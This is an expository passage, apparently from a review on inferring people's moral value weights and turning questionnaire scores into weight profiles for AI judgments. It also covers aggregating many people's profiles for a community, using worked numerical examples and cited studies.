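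The evidence is weakest for moral judgments. ValuePrism has no individual raters, so the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a "rater" and used its labels across situations as the ratings. Predicting how "honesty" bears on a new situation is easier than predicting the verdict of a person who also cares about loyalty. The 70% is also a share of what the decoder could learn from the examples, and what it could learn may be only a small part of what drives a person's judgments. Short histories often contain little information about individual weights, in any format.

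The profiles seem to affect predictions in a sensible way. Given two profiles and two sets of predicted answers, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. In one example, about refusing a vaccine, it had to match one set of predictions to a profile prioritizing the collective good and the other to a profile prioritizing individual liberty. The researchers had picked the profiles with the most different predictions, so profiles with more similar predictions would probably be harder to match.

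### Turning a text profile into weights

A developer who wants numbers could ask a language model to read the profile and rate each value from 0 to 100. This is quick, but like people's own ratings, the numbers would describe each value's general importance instead of how much of one value the person would give up for another.

A better approach is to have the decoder judge a large set of cases as the person in the profile would, and fit weights to those verdicts with logistic regression. The cases have relevance scores, so the weights are rates of exchange. But the standard errors will be misleading, because they measure uncertainty about the decoder, not the person. Having the decoder judge 10,000 cases can make loyalty's weight look exact to three decimal places, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a person whose profile came from ten real ratings.

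Both conversions lose whatever doesn't fit the list of values, as well as any conditions, such as loyalty to friends unless they have hurt somebody. The fitted weight for loyalty will then be an average that depends on how many of the cases involve a friend who has hurt somebody. The developer could compare the verdicts from the text with those from the weights to find where this matters, and keep the sentence that states the condition for those cases. If the original ratings are still available, it is better to fit the weights to them directly and use the text only to decide which values to include.

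Wojtowicz and colleagues' system avoids much of this loss by linking words to numbers from the start. Each dimension has a name, a description of its low and high ends, and five verbal grades, each tied to a number. When someone changes a grade, these numbers determine how far the program moves the weight. However, people can only express priorities on the ten dimensions provided.

### Telling values from mistakes

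All these methods infer values from behavior, but behavior also reflects mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone can't separate values from mistakes. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behavior, because there is always a planner that produces that behavior whatever the reward is.

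In the expense case, a person who never reports friends may give loyalty a high weight and judge well. They may instead give it a low weight but always exaggerate how much a friend would suffer. Or all their values may be the reverse of what they seem, and they may always choose the option they consider worse. With suitable details, all three explanations predict the same verdict in every case, so collecting more verdicts won't help distinguish them.

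When theories fit equally well, people usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule can favor absurd explanations of a person's behavior, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script, or that they want only to do exactly what they do. Both are close to the shortest possible explanation of the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a reasonable explanation to be longer because it has to specify many biases in detail.

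That last step is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable account could be very complicated and still be the shortest one that produces the behavior. Even then, simplicity wouldn't be enough to determine whether a person values loyalty or hates it, because reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

The problem is mostly harmless if the profile only has to predict verdicts. The weights describe someone's verdicts, mistakes included, so the predictions will hold as long as the mistakes stay the same. The problem becomes serious if the model has to give the verdict the person would endorse on reflection, and it also matters if circumstances change. Someone who exaggerates how much a punishment would hurt a friend might report the friend after learning that the penalty is only a warning, and a profile that credits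 them with great loyalty would not predict this.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that observation can't supply. Every fit in this section already includes some. Requiring positive weights rules out the person whose values are all reversed, and logistic regression assumes that mistakes are random. A follow-up post, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that such an assumption can be much simpler than the values it picks out. Its example is a short program that searches an agent's code for one part that scores outcomes and another that acts on the scores. According to the post, this program would find nothing in a human brain, so the example shows that a simple assumption is possible but doesn't provide one that works for people.

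Other researchers assume that people make a particular kind of mistake and estimate it along with their values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences together with false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. A few actions often fit several explanations, but the model can estimate how plausible each one is, and it captured the range of explanations that people gave for the same behavior. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that a deliberate system and a second system both influence every choice. Under that assumption, researchers can't isolate the deliberate preferences from choices between two options, but they can from how those choices shift when a third option is added. In a moral case, the third option might be "speak to the friend privately", added to "report" and "don't report". A developer would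 need many repeated choices to measure the shift, and past records rarely contain them.

*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly treating people as rational can give worse estimates of what they want than ignoring their behavior and keeping the initial guess. A correct model of their irrationality can reveal more about what they want, because their mistakes depend on their goals.

Random error may still explain a lot of the inconsistency in people's judgments. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), economists reanalyzed experiments that compared people's choices with their stated valuations of the same options. Once they allowed for noise, 80% to 90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences. But this agreement often broke down when they used a person's own stated valuation to predict that person's choices. Random error is therefore a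 reasonable first assumption for a group but a riskier one for an individual. Written reasons can help with individuals, but only if the developer makes another normative assumption, that people report their reasons honestly and accurately.

### Consent to an inferred profile

Someone can agree to judge a case without agreeing to let others infer their values from it. People who fill in a questionnaire about their values know what they are disclosing, but if an employer fits a profile to an employee's old decisions about expense claims, the employee may never learn that the profile describes them as putting friends above honesty.

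Inferring values from past judgments can reveal sensitive information. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, the researchers grouped OpinionQA respondents by text profile without using their demographics, and one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives. The paper warns that people may not want their underlying values exposed and suggests that it may be better for them to create their own profiles, for example through interviews, so that they can choose what to reveal. It also warns that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily, so an inferred profile can misrepresent the person.

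The same paper suggests letting people edit a profile after a model has inferred it, which is easier with a paragraph of text than with a list of numbers. It compares this to John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments until the two fit together. Editing can improve accuracy, as it did for the dilemmas in *From Weights to Words*. But in the movie study, people who could confirm or remove inferences preferred the resulting summaries even though these predicted their choices no better. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, though it is a good reason to use the profile on their behalf.

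Before fitting a profile, a developer should ask the person for permission and explain which of their past judgments will be used. The person should then be able to read the result in plain words, correct it and delete it. Corrected weights should be labeled as stated, because they may no longer match the verdicts they were inferred from. If someone declines, the developer can ask them directly about the few trade-offs that matter, or use equal weights and tell them so.

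## Converting questionnaire scores into weights

People who fill in a values questionnaire score every value it covers, so a developer may be able to build a weight profile from their existing answers. Researchers have also tested the main questionnaires on thousands of people, which nobody has done for most homemade lists of values. But these questionnaires are meant to describe people and compare groups. None of them has respondents state how much of one value they would give up for another, so turning the scores into weights requires several assumptions, some of which can reverse a verdict.

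### What the questionnaires ask

| Questionnaire | Items | What it covers | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) | 30 | Five moral foundations, six items each | Relevance or agreement, usually 0 to 5 |
| MFQ-2 | 36 | Six moral foundations, six items each | How well a statement describes the person, 1 to 5 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) | 57 | 19 values, three items each | How similar a described person is to the respondent, 1 to 6 |
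| World Values Survey, ethical norms | 19 | 19 actions | Never justifiable (1) to always justifiable (10) |

The first two questionnaires come from moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a few kinds of moral intuition but that cultures differ in how much importance they give each. The original foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of the MFQ-30 asks how relevant certain considerations are when the person judges right and wrong, such as "whether or not someone acted unfairly". The other half asks how much the person agrees with moral statements. A foundation's score is the average of its six answers.

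Some of those statements are closer to verdicts than to values. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* gives "It can never be right to kill a human being" as a care item, but a very caring person who accepts killing in self-defense might disagree with it. A loyalty item asks whether people should stay loyal to relatives who have done something wrong, which is nearly the question in the expense case. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects instead that the statements are too general to capture the context-specific judgments their developers wanted.

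The MFQ-2, which Mohammad Atari and colleagues published in 2023, consists entirely of statements, such as the care item "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". It splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match what people contribute). The list of foundations may still be incomplete. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* mentions liberty, honor and ownership as other candidates, and *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* added nine liberty items to the MFQ-30.

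The PVQ measures the values in Shalom Schwartz's theory. Schwartz defines values as general goals that guide people across situations, and he arranges 19 of them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones far apart. They fall into four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Many of the values, such as achievement and pleasure, aren't especially moral, and Schwartz doesn't consider any of them good or bad in itself. A PVQ profile therefore suits advice about careers or family life better than verdicts on wrongdoing.

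Of the 290 items in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the 19 that ask whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are justifiable. The answers don't show which values are behind them. Someone who says divorce is never justifiable may be thinking of religion, of children or of broken promises. A developer could treat the 19 answers as past judgments and infer weights from them by regression, but the word "divorce" leaves out almost everything needed for a relevance score, such as who gets hurt and why the couple is separating.

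### Reliability and comparability

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the items on one value go together more closely. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum. *The immorality of too much money* gave the MFQ-2 to people in 20 nations, with these results for two of them:

| Foundation | Alpha in Argentina | Alpha in Belgium |
|---|---|---|
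| Care | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Equality | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Loyalty | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Authority | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Proportionality | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Purity | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The MFQ-30 can be much less internally consistent. In the Polish sample of *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, alpha was 0.61 for care and 0.56 for fairness.

Alpha gives a rough idea of how far one person's score may be off. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores across people multiplied by √(1 − alpha). Suppose the standard deviation is 0.7 points on the five-point scale. With the Belgian alphas, the standard error is then 0.24 for care, 0.30 for loyalty, and 0.38 for the difference between them. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 0.75 points, so a Belgian who scores 4.5 on loyalty and 4.0 on care may not value loyalty more than care. Averaging 100 people's scores shrinks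 the margin to less than 0.1, so the questionnaire can measure a group much more precisely than any one of its members.

Alpha comes from a single sitting, so even a high alpha doesn't establish retest reliability. People can answer six loyalty items consistently today and give lower answers to all six next month. The margin of 0.75 may therefore be too small for a profile that has to last. A stray answer affects a PVQ score more than an MFQ score because the PVQ has only three items per value. Changing one answer by one point moves a PVQ score by 0.33 and an MFQ score by 0.17.

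Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, meaning that the same score reflects the same level of concern in each country. The MFQ-30 has often failed to show this. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, large Western samples supported its five foundations, but the five-factor model failed to converge in a study of 27 countries. Another study found no support for invariance between Iran and the United States. Problems also appear within Western countries. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* tested a 20-item Dutch version on 1,496 students and found that five foundations were too many for the data, with very high correlations between fairness and purity. The questionnaire's shortened form may partly explain this result.

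The MFQ-2 did better across 19 countries, but it can still give odd results. When Haslett and colleagues compared 517 Chinese and 515 American participants, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. On the 19 World Values Survey items, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals, as one would expect. Haslett and colleagues interpret the MFQ-2 result as showing that moral priorities vary a lot within China. It could also mean that the Chinese answers contained more random error, since noisy answers are further from any average. In either case, a Chinese person's country poorly predicts their MFQ-2 profile.

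### From scores to weights

The developer first averages a person's answers to the items for each value, then subtracts that person's average over all values to get centred scores. The developer then matches the questionnaire's values to the ones the system uses and rescales the scores into weights.

Centring is necessary for comparing people because some agree with almost everything. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected MFQ-2 answers from 4,309 people in 21 countries and sorted them into six clusters by their scores. People in one cluster agreed most with all six foundations. Their raw scores make them look more loyal, more caring and more respectful of authority than others, but don't show what they would do when loyalty and care conflict. Centring subtracts each person's average, which removes the general tendency to agree and leaves their relative priorities.

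Matching the values sounds like a formality, but in a close case it can decide the verdict. Suppose someone's MFQ-2 scores are 4.5 for loyalty, 4.0 for care, 4.0 for proportionality, 3.5 for equality, 3.5 for authority and 3.0 for purity. The expense case needs weights for loyalty, care, fairness and honesty. The MFQ-2 has two kinds of fairness and no honesty foundation. The developer might fill the gap by giving honesty the person's average score, 3.75, and then take fairness from either proportionality or equality. They also have to choose whether the bottom of the scale, "Does not describe me at all", counts as 1 or as 0. These are the resulting values of S:

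| Source of the fairness score | Scale coded 1 to 5 | Scale coded 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | +0.01 | −0.002 |
| Equality | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Only one of the four combinations yields a verdict to report the friend. Proportionality is arguably the better match, because padding an expense claim means taking more than one has earned, and a score of "not at all" should arguably mean a weight of zero. But the honesty score is made up, and honesty is the most relevant value in the case. It would be better to ask the person about honesty directly, along with one or two of the questionnaire's values so the new answer is on a comparable scale.

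Schwartz's list has the same gap. Its nearest value is dependability, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh described to their human raters as "being responsible and having loyalty to others". In the expense case, that value would count both for and against reporting the friend.

### Why centred scores can't serve as weights

Centred scores can be negative, which makes them unsuitable for direct use in the weighted sum. The person in the earlier example rated loyalty at 90, honesty at 80, fairness at 70 and care at 60. Their average is 75, so care's centred score is −15.

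| Value | Rating | Centred score | Relevance × valence | Contribution from the rating | Contribution from the centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 90 | +15 | −0.8 | −72 | −12 |
| Honesty | 80 | +5 | +0.9 | +72 | +4.5 |
| Fairness | 70 | −5 | +0.6 | +42 | −3 |
| Care | 60 | −15 | −0.5 | −30 | +7.5 |
| **Total** | | **0** | | **+12** | **−3** |

Care counts against reporting the friend, who will suffer for it, so its valence is negative. Multiplying that valence by a negative score turns care into a reason to report, while fairness becomes a reason not to. The verdict flips from reporting to not reporting. The error is clearer when care is the only value at stake, because an act that only hurts someone would get a positive S and the system would call it acceptable.

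A centred score of −15 for care means that care matters less to a person than their other values do on average, but using that score as a weight would treat them as being in favor of suffering. The usual rescaling, which divides each score by the total, can't fix this because centred scores always add up to zero.

The simplest fix is to add the same number to every centred score so that they all become positive. If K is that number, the expense case gives:

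S = 0.05 − 0.75/K

Adding back the person's own average, 75, returns the original ratings and an S of +0.04. A larger K makes the weights more equal, and S approaches the 0.05 that equal weights give. A smaller K exaggerates the differences between the weights, and at K = 15 both care's weight and S reach zero. For this person, every K that keeps all four weights positive gives the verdict to report. Other people's verdicts will depend on K, which the questionnaire doesn't determine.

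Another option is to make each weight proportional to e^(c/T), where c is the centred score and T is a constant. The weights are then always positive, and a general tendency to rate things highly doesn't affect them. But the verdict can depend on T, which sets how steeply the weights fall as scores drop. In the example, the verdict is to report if a ten-point drop in the rating cuts the weight by less than about a quarter, and not to report if it cuts the weight by more. The questionnaire gives the order of the values and a rough idea of the gaps between them, and a few trade-off questions about pairs of cases can then set T.

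Haslett and colleagues centred each person's answers and then divided them by their spread. This suits their purpose of comparing patterns of answers, but it is a mistake when building weights. Someone who rates four values at 90, 80, 70 and 60 gets the same scores as someone who rates them at 78, 76, 74 and 72. The second person's weights should be closer together, because they consider the values almost equal.

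### Selecting priorities instead of weighing them

Centred scores are much better for choosing which values a model should attend to. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used them this way in the experiment on personalized advice. They started with 959 people from a nationally representative US sample who had completed the 57-item PVQ, and picked 152 profiles that were as different from one another as possible, eight with each of the 19 values ranked first. The results therefore describe an unusually varied group rather than typical Americans.

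A language model scores each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the value's centred score and targets the two values with the highest products. In the expense case, using the finer relevance scores from earlier, loyalty gets 15 × 0.8 = 12 and honesty gets 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the system selects those two. Fairness and care have negative scores and go into the prompt as lower priorities. The system doesn't then add up the signed scores, so a negative score never counts as an argument for the wrong side.

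The rule has two weaknesses. First, an irrelevant value gets a product of zero, which is higher than the product for any relevant value the person rates below their average. If only one relevant value has a positive centred score, the formula as written would select an irrelevant value as the second target, so a developer should limit the choice to relevant values. Second, the sign of a centred score depends on which other values are on the list. If the person in the example had also rated tradition, at 30, their average would drop to 66 and fairness would move from −5 to +4, which would take it out of the group of lower priorities.

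Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method on dilemmas from a set of 1,501 that language models had written, each with two values in conflict and a defensible case for both sides. The rank correlations given earlier, between the values another model found in the advice and the person's own, came from Llama-3.1-8B. They repeated the test with two other models:

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
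|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Selected values only | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |

Demographic details made almost no difference. The selected values did better than the full profile with all three models, which is good evidence for selection. The list of lower priorities seems important to this result. In a separate test with Llama, removing that list cut the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as for the full profile.

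They also used the two selected values to steer the model more directly. One method added a direction for each value to the model's internal states while it wrote, and the other used a small add-on for each value, trained on pairs of answers. Combined with the prompt, these methods raised Llama's correlation to 0.478 and 0.522, but the reasoning got somewhat worse. A language model rated the logic of the advice 4.0 out of 5 with no personalization and 3.4 with the trained add-ons. Human raters saw a smaller drop, from 4.1 to 3.9.

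The method worked less well for people whose priorities differ from those models express by default. With the selected values in the prompt, Qwen's correlation was 0.61 for people who put concern for all humanity first and 0.45 for people who put dominance first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' cautious, prosocial training makes self-interested values harder to express. Even an accurate profile can therefore have less effect for some people.

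In one example, adding a profile reversed the model's advice. Someone is offered a funded six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors, but elderly neighbors and a sister with newborn twins rely on them. Without a profile, or with demographics only, the model advised staying home. Given the profile of a person who values achievement and independence, it recommended the residency under every method.

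That doesn't mean the person would have gone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the values that the advice expresses, and they state that they aren't trying to predict what users would choose. Their measure is also close to the instruction, since the prompt tells the model to favor the person's top relevant values and the rater checks whether those values stand out. A high correlation shows that the model can follow a profile, but testing whether the profile leads to the right verdict requires comparing the model's answers with people's own choices.

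### Do questionnaire scores predict choices?

Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, made that comparison with UniMoral, a dataset covering Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some of its dilemmas are variations on classic ones from moral psychology, such as whether to steal a drug for a dying spouse, and others come from Reddit. In each language, three people chose between two actions in each of 488 dilemmas, making 1,464 choices in total. They also wrote a short description of themselves and completed the MFQ-2 and Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which measures cultural dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

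Three small models then predicted which action a particular person had chosen, using one kind of information about that person at a time: the MFQ-2 results, the cultural scores, the self-description or an example of an earlier decision. Kumar and Jurgens scored the predictions with a weighted F1, an accuracy measure on which guessing would score about 50. Averaged over the languages and models, the scores were 57.0 with the MFQ-2, 56.8 with the self-description, 55.3 with an earlier decision and 55.2 with the cultural scores.

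The MFQ-2 ranked first, but Kumar and Jurgens report that even its result was not significantly different from chance. A paragraph that people wrote about themselves did almost as well as the MFQ-2's 36 items. The published results include no run without personal information, and a model could score above 50 by guessing which action most people prefer, so some or all of the seven points may have nothing to do with the profile. Scores also varied widely. The best was 66.4, from Phi-3.5-mini in English, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 never scored above 55.1 with the MFQ-2 in any language.

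The weak result may have several causes, not all of them flaws in the questionnaire. The models had at most eight billion parameters and are far behind current ones. The prompt that Kumar and Jurgens published for a related task lists the foundations from most to least valued, which gives the model their order but not how far apart they are. The model also has to infer which foundations each action serves, whereas a weighted sum would use explicit relevance scores. However, nobody has shown that a better model or a formula would do much better with the same MFQ-2 answers, and profiles based on moral foundations have also failed to bring models closer to whole communities' judgments. For now, a developer should treat weights converted from a questionnaire as a first guess and correct them using the person's judgments of actual cases.

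### Turning World Values Survey answers into Schwartz values

The World Values Survey is attractive because it is large. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, has about 95,000 usable respondents, but it doesn't score them on Schwartz's values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a conversion to those values to compare people with 106 language models.

Five language models judged which of ten Schwartz values each of 242 survey items involves, and a majority vote decided the labels. Respondents' answers were then converted to numbers between 0 and 1 in equal steps. For the question of how important friends are in the respondent's life, "very important" scores 1, "rather important" 0.66, "not very important" 0.33 and "not at all important" 0. A respondent's score for a value is the average over all items with that label.

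All five models labeled the friends question as stimulation and conformity, but benevolence fits friendship much better by Zhang and colleagues' own definitions. They define benevolence as preserving and enhancing the welfare of close others, stimulation as excitement, novelty and challenge, and conformity as restraint from actions that may upset or harm others. They present the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but language models learn from similar text and can share the same mistakes, so five votes are much weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be.

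Using one answer to score both stimulation and conformity is also a problem because stimulation belongs to openness to change and conformity to conservation, which conflict in Schwartz's theory. Someone who says friends are very important scores 1 on both values, so the item makes the two scores move together when they should move in opposite directions. It also can't show which value matters more to the person, which is the only information a weight profile needs from it.

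The averages also give every item equal influence. If the tradition label covers 20 items about religious practice and one about family customs, the tradition score will mostly measure religion. A secular person devoted to family customs will get a low score, and no one could detect or correct the error from that profile alone.

Zhang and colleagues don't centre each person's scores, which may have produced one of their main findings about people. They sorted respondents into five types. The second largest, the Quiet Conformist, contains 24.4% of respondents, scores low on all ten values, and is most common in South and Southeast Asia and parts of the Middle East. These people may really have subdued values, or they may have the same priorities as everyone else and simply give lower answers. Clustering raw scores would group them together in either case. D3CODE found the opposite kind of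 cluster, whose members agreed with everything. Centring each person's scores and repeating the clustering would show which explanation is right.

Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, used more human checking in a similar conversion. They condensed the World Values Survey into ten variables, such as religiosity, trust and national pride, with 32 possible levels in total. A language model scored each level from 1 to 5 on the six MFQ-2 foundations, and a team of anthropologists validated the scores. Their review should catch errors as visible as the one about friends, but it still depends on what the anthropologists find plausible, and they may misjudge how strongly national pride is associated with loyalty to a friend.

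A direct test would give the survey items and the PVQ to the same few hundred people. For each person, the developer would centre both sets of scores and check whether the two sets rank the values in the same order. A high correlation across people on each value isn't enough, because a general tendency to give high answers would raise all of the correlations. If the rankings don't match, relabelling the worst items by hand may help. Until a mapping passes a test like this, it is safer to use the survey answers directly, for example as a measure of how justifiable people in a country consider divorce, than to infer value weights from them.

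## Building a weight profile for a community

A company or a town may want one model to judge cases for everybody in it, so a developer has to turn many people's weights into something a single system can use. The developer first decides who belongs to the community and samples its members, then builds a profile for each person sampled, either by asking them or by using shared records such as surveys and forum posts. The developer can then combine the profiles into one or keep the differences between them.

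### Averaging weights or counting verdicts

Suppose a company has 100 employees. Loyalty has a weight of 0.20 for 55 of them and 0.45 for the other 45, and the remaining three values share the rest equally. The verdict in the expense case flips when loyalty's weight passes 0.294, so 55 employees would report the friend and 45 wouldn't. The developer could give the model any of four things:

| Output | Loyalty's weight | Verdict in the expense case |
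|---|---|---|
| Average profile | 0.3125 | Don't report |
| Median profile | 0.20 | Report |
| Two cluster profiles | 0.20 and 0.45 | Report for one group, don't report for the other |
| Distribution of profiles | 0.20 in 55% of draws, 0.45 in 45% | Report in 55% of draws |

The average profile gives the verdict that most employees reject, and nobody holds its weight for loyalty. S is a sum of weights times fixed scores, so the S of the average profile equals the average of everyone's S. S is +0.107 for the 55 employees and −0.177 for the 45, so the average is −0.021. Averaging therefore lets a minority with one-sided weights outvote a majority with more even weights, while counting verdicts gives each person one vote.

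Everyone's weights sum to 1, so S can't show how much a person cares about the case overall. Someone who cares deeply about all four values has the same influence as someone who barely cares about any of them. This weakens one possible defense of the average, which is that the minority feels more strongly.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed fitting a set of weights to each person's moral choices and then averaging the weights. It used 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 people on the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analyzed how this averaging affects a minority.

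Their model has two groups, each with identical weights inside the group, and cases that vary evenly in every direction. The minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' weights diverge. If α is the minority's share and φ is the angle between the two sets of weights, the minority wins θ/φ of the disputes, where:

tan θ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

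A 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes when its profile is 90 degrees from the majority's, and 13% when it is 150 degrees away. Profiles with only positive weights can't be more than 90 degrees apart, so the worst shortfalls don't apply to them. The result describes the share of wins over many disputes, so the minority can still win a single one, as it does in the expense case.

Averaging also rewards people for misreporting their weights. If the 55 employees claimed a loyalty weight of 0.16 instead of 0.20, the average would fall to 0.2905 and the verdict would change to reporting. The 45 could exaggerate in the other direction. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority in their model can always cancel out the minority's influence. Whenever the reports settle into a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute, even if its members don't coordinate.

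The median is harder to manipulate, because one person who exaggerates usually can't move it. But if everyone within each of the two groups has the same weights, the median is the majority's profile and the minority has no influence. Taking the median of each value separately can also produce a profile that suits nobody. Suppose each of three people gives a weight of 0.6 to a different value and 0.2 to each of the other two. All three medians are 0.2, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives equal weights, even though each person has a clear first priority.

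Drawing one member's profile at random for each case would settle 45% of the disputes in the minority's favor, and nobody would gain by lying. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have long disliked this method because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. In a company, two employees with identical cases could also get opposite verdicts.

The remaining option is to work out each member's verdict and let them vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) calls this virtual democracy and looks for voting rules that are fairer to minorities over a series of decisions than averaging is. The weak point of virtual democracy is the quality of the individual profiles. Each Moral Machine session had only 13 comparisons, so models of single respondents were inaccurate, and earlier work got better accuracy by grouping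 respondents by country. Random errors in people's weights tend to cancel out when a developer averages the weights, but the same errors pull the result toward an even split when the developer counts verdicts.

For a moral verdict, counting how many members would choose each option is usually the better default, and the model should give the split along with the verdict. An employee learns much more from "55 of 100 would report" than from "report".

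### Rules for combining profiles

The median and the average belong to one family of rules. Lera-Leri and colleagues choose the consensus R that minimizes its total distance from the members' own positions:

U = (Σ w × |Rᵢ − R|^p)^(1/p)

Rᵢ is one member's position, such as a weight or a rank, and w is that member's influence. The number p sets how much large disagreements count. At p = 1 the rule gives the median, and at p = 2 it gives the average. As p approaches infinity, only the member furthest from the consensus matters, so the result is halfway between the two extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. The first label is slightly misleading here, because utilitarians usually add up the strength of everyone's preferences, which gives the verdict of the average profile (p = 2).

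In the company, loyalty's weight is 0.20 at p = 1, 0.3125 at p = 2, 0.319 at p = 3 and 0.325 at p = ∞. The verdict changes from reporting to not reporting at a p of about 1.4, so a developer who picks p = 2 because averages are familiar has decided against reporting without realizing it.

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the family on 795 participants in the Dutch energy survey. Cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place at p = 1, and cost-effectiveness came first alone from p = 2 to p = 10. At p = ∞ all five values tied. The largest gap between a participant's ranking of a value and the consensus fell from three places to two, while the average gap rose by 8%. The smaller maximum gap came with a serious drawback, because a consensus in which every value ties sets no priorities.

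The method did worse at combining people's views on which values are relevant to which policies. For every pairing of a value with a policy, at most half of the participants thought the value was relevant, so the consensus at p = 1 was that no value was relevant to any policy. At p = ∞, the consensus was that every value was half relevant to every policy. Only the average kept useful detail, such as the 45% of participants who linked leadership to the policy of letting the municipality take charge.

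A second test combined 34 European countries' priorities between religiosity and permissiveness, and the result depended on how the community was defined. When every country had equal influence, religiosity came out ahead at every p tested. When influence depended on population, permissiveness came out ahead at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity did from p = 3 upward. At p = ∞ the influence weights drop out of the formula, so the consensus of 0.58 for religiosity is the midpoint between Georgia, where 94% of people consider religion important, and the Czech Republic, where 22% do.

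Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest choosing p by plotting how far each consensus is from the two extremes. The consensus was equally far from both extremes near p = 3 in the Dutch data and between p = 2 and p = 3 in the European data, so the same p can be more egalitarian in one community than in another. They also recommend checking how much the average member loses each time the most distant member gains.

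Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, give more general guidelines. They recommend p = 1 when people's values are similar and the sample is representative. They prefer p = ∞ when people are polarized or a minority needs special protection, as in a decision about replacing stairs with ramps. They suggest an intermediate p for cases such as a city budget vote in which wealthier residents are more likely to take part.

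The advice on turnout is doubtful because a higher p gives more influence to the people furthest from the consensus, who aren't necessarily the ones who didn't vote. Giving poorer residents' answers more influence would correct the imbalance directly. The advice on polarization also has a drawback, since the egalitarian profile for the company is again one that no employee holds.

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a more useful rule, minimal decision divergence. It chooses the consensus profile whose decisions, rather than weights, are closest to those of people's own profiles. In the expense case, any loyalty weight below 0.294 gives the same decision as 55 employees' own profiles, and any weight above it agrees with 45, so the rule would pick a weight below 0.294. A developer could apply the rule by testing candidate profiles on a large set of past cases, but Abia Alonso and colleagues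 had not yet built a method for doing this.

They also warn against combining opposite interpretations of a value. Some people think security requires gun control, while others think it requires owning a gun, and the average of the two may be a view that nobody holds. One remedy is to split the value into "public security" and "personal security". Another is to have people discuss what the value means first, although discussion has its own biases, such as groupthink.

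### A few profiles instead of one

Cluster profiles preserve the main disagreements within a community. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take this approach, defining a society's value system as a shared understanding of what each value means plus a separate set of priorities for each group.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets people limit how far a group's profile may move from their own. It links people whose profiles are within each other's limits. Linked profiles then move toward one another step by step, and a link breaks if the gap exceeds either person's limit. Each set of people who remain connected ends up with one shared profile.

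They tested this on 876 participants in the Dutch energy survey. Nobody had asked the participants for their limits, so the researchers set them using the distances between profiles. The strictest limits gave 45 groups, many with a single member, and progressively looser ones gave eight, three and one. With eight groups, the policy of becoming a major energy supplier was one group's first choice and another's last. Among European countries, moderate limits gave two groups. One was mostly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and leaned toward religiosity, while the other was mostly Western European and leaned toward permissiveness.

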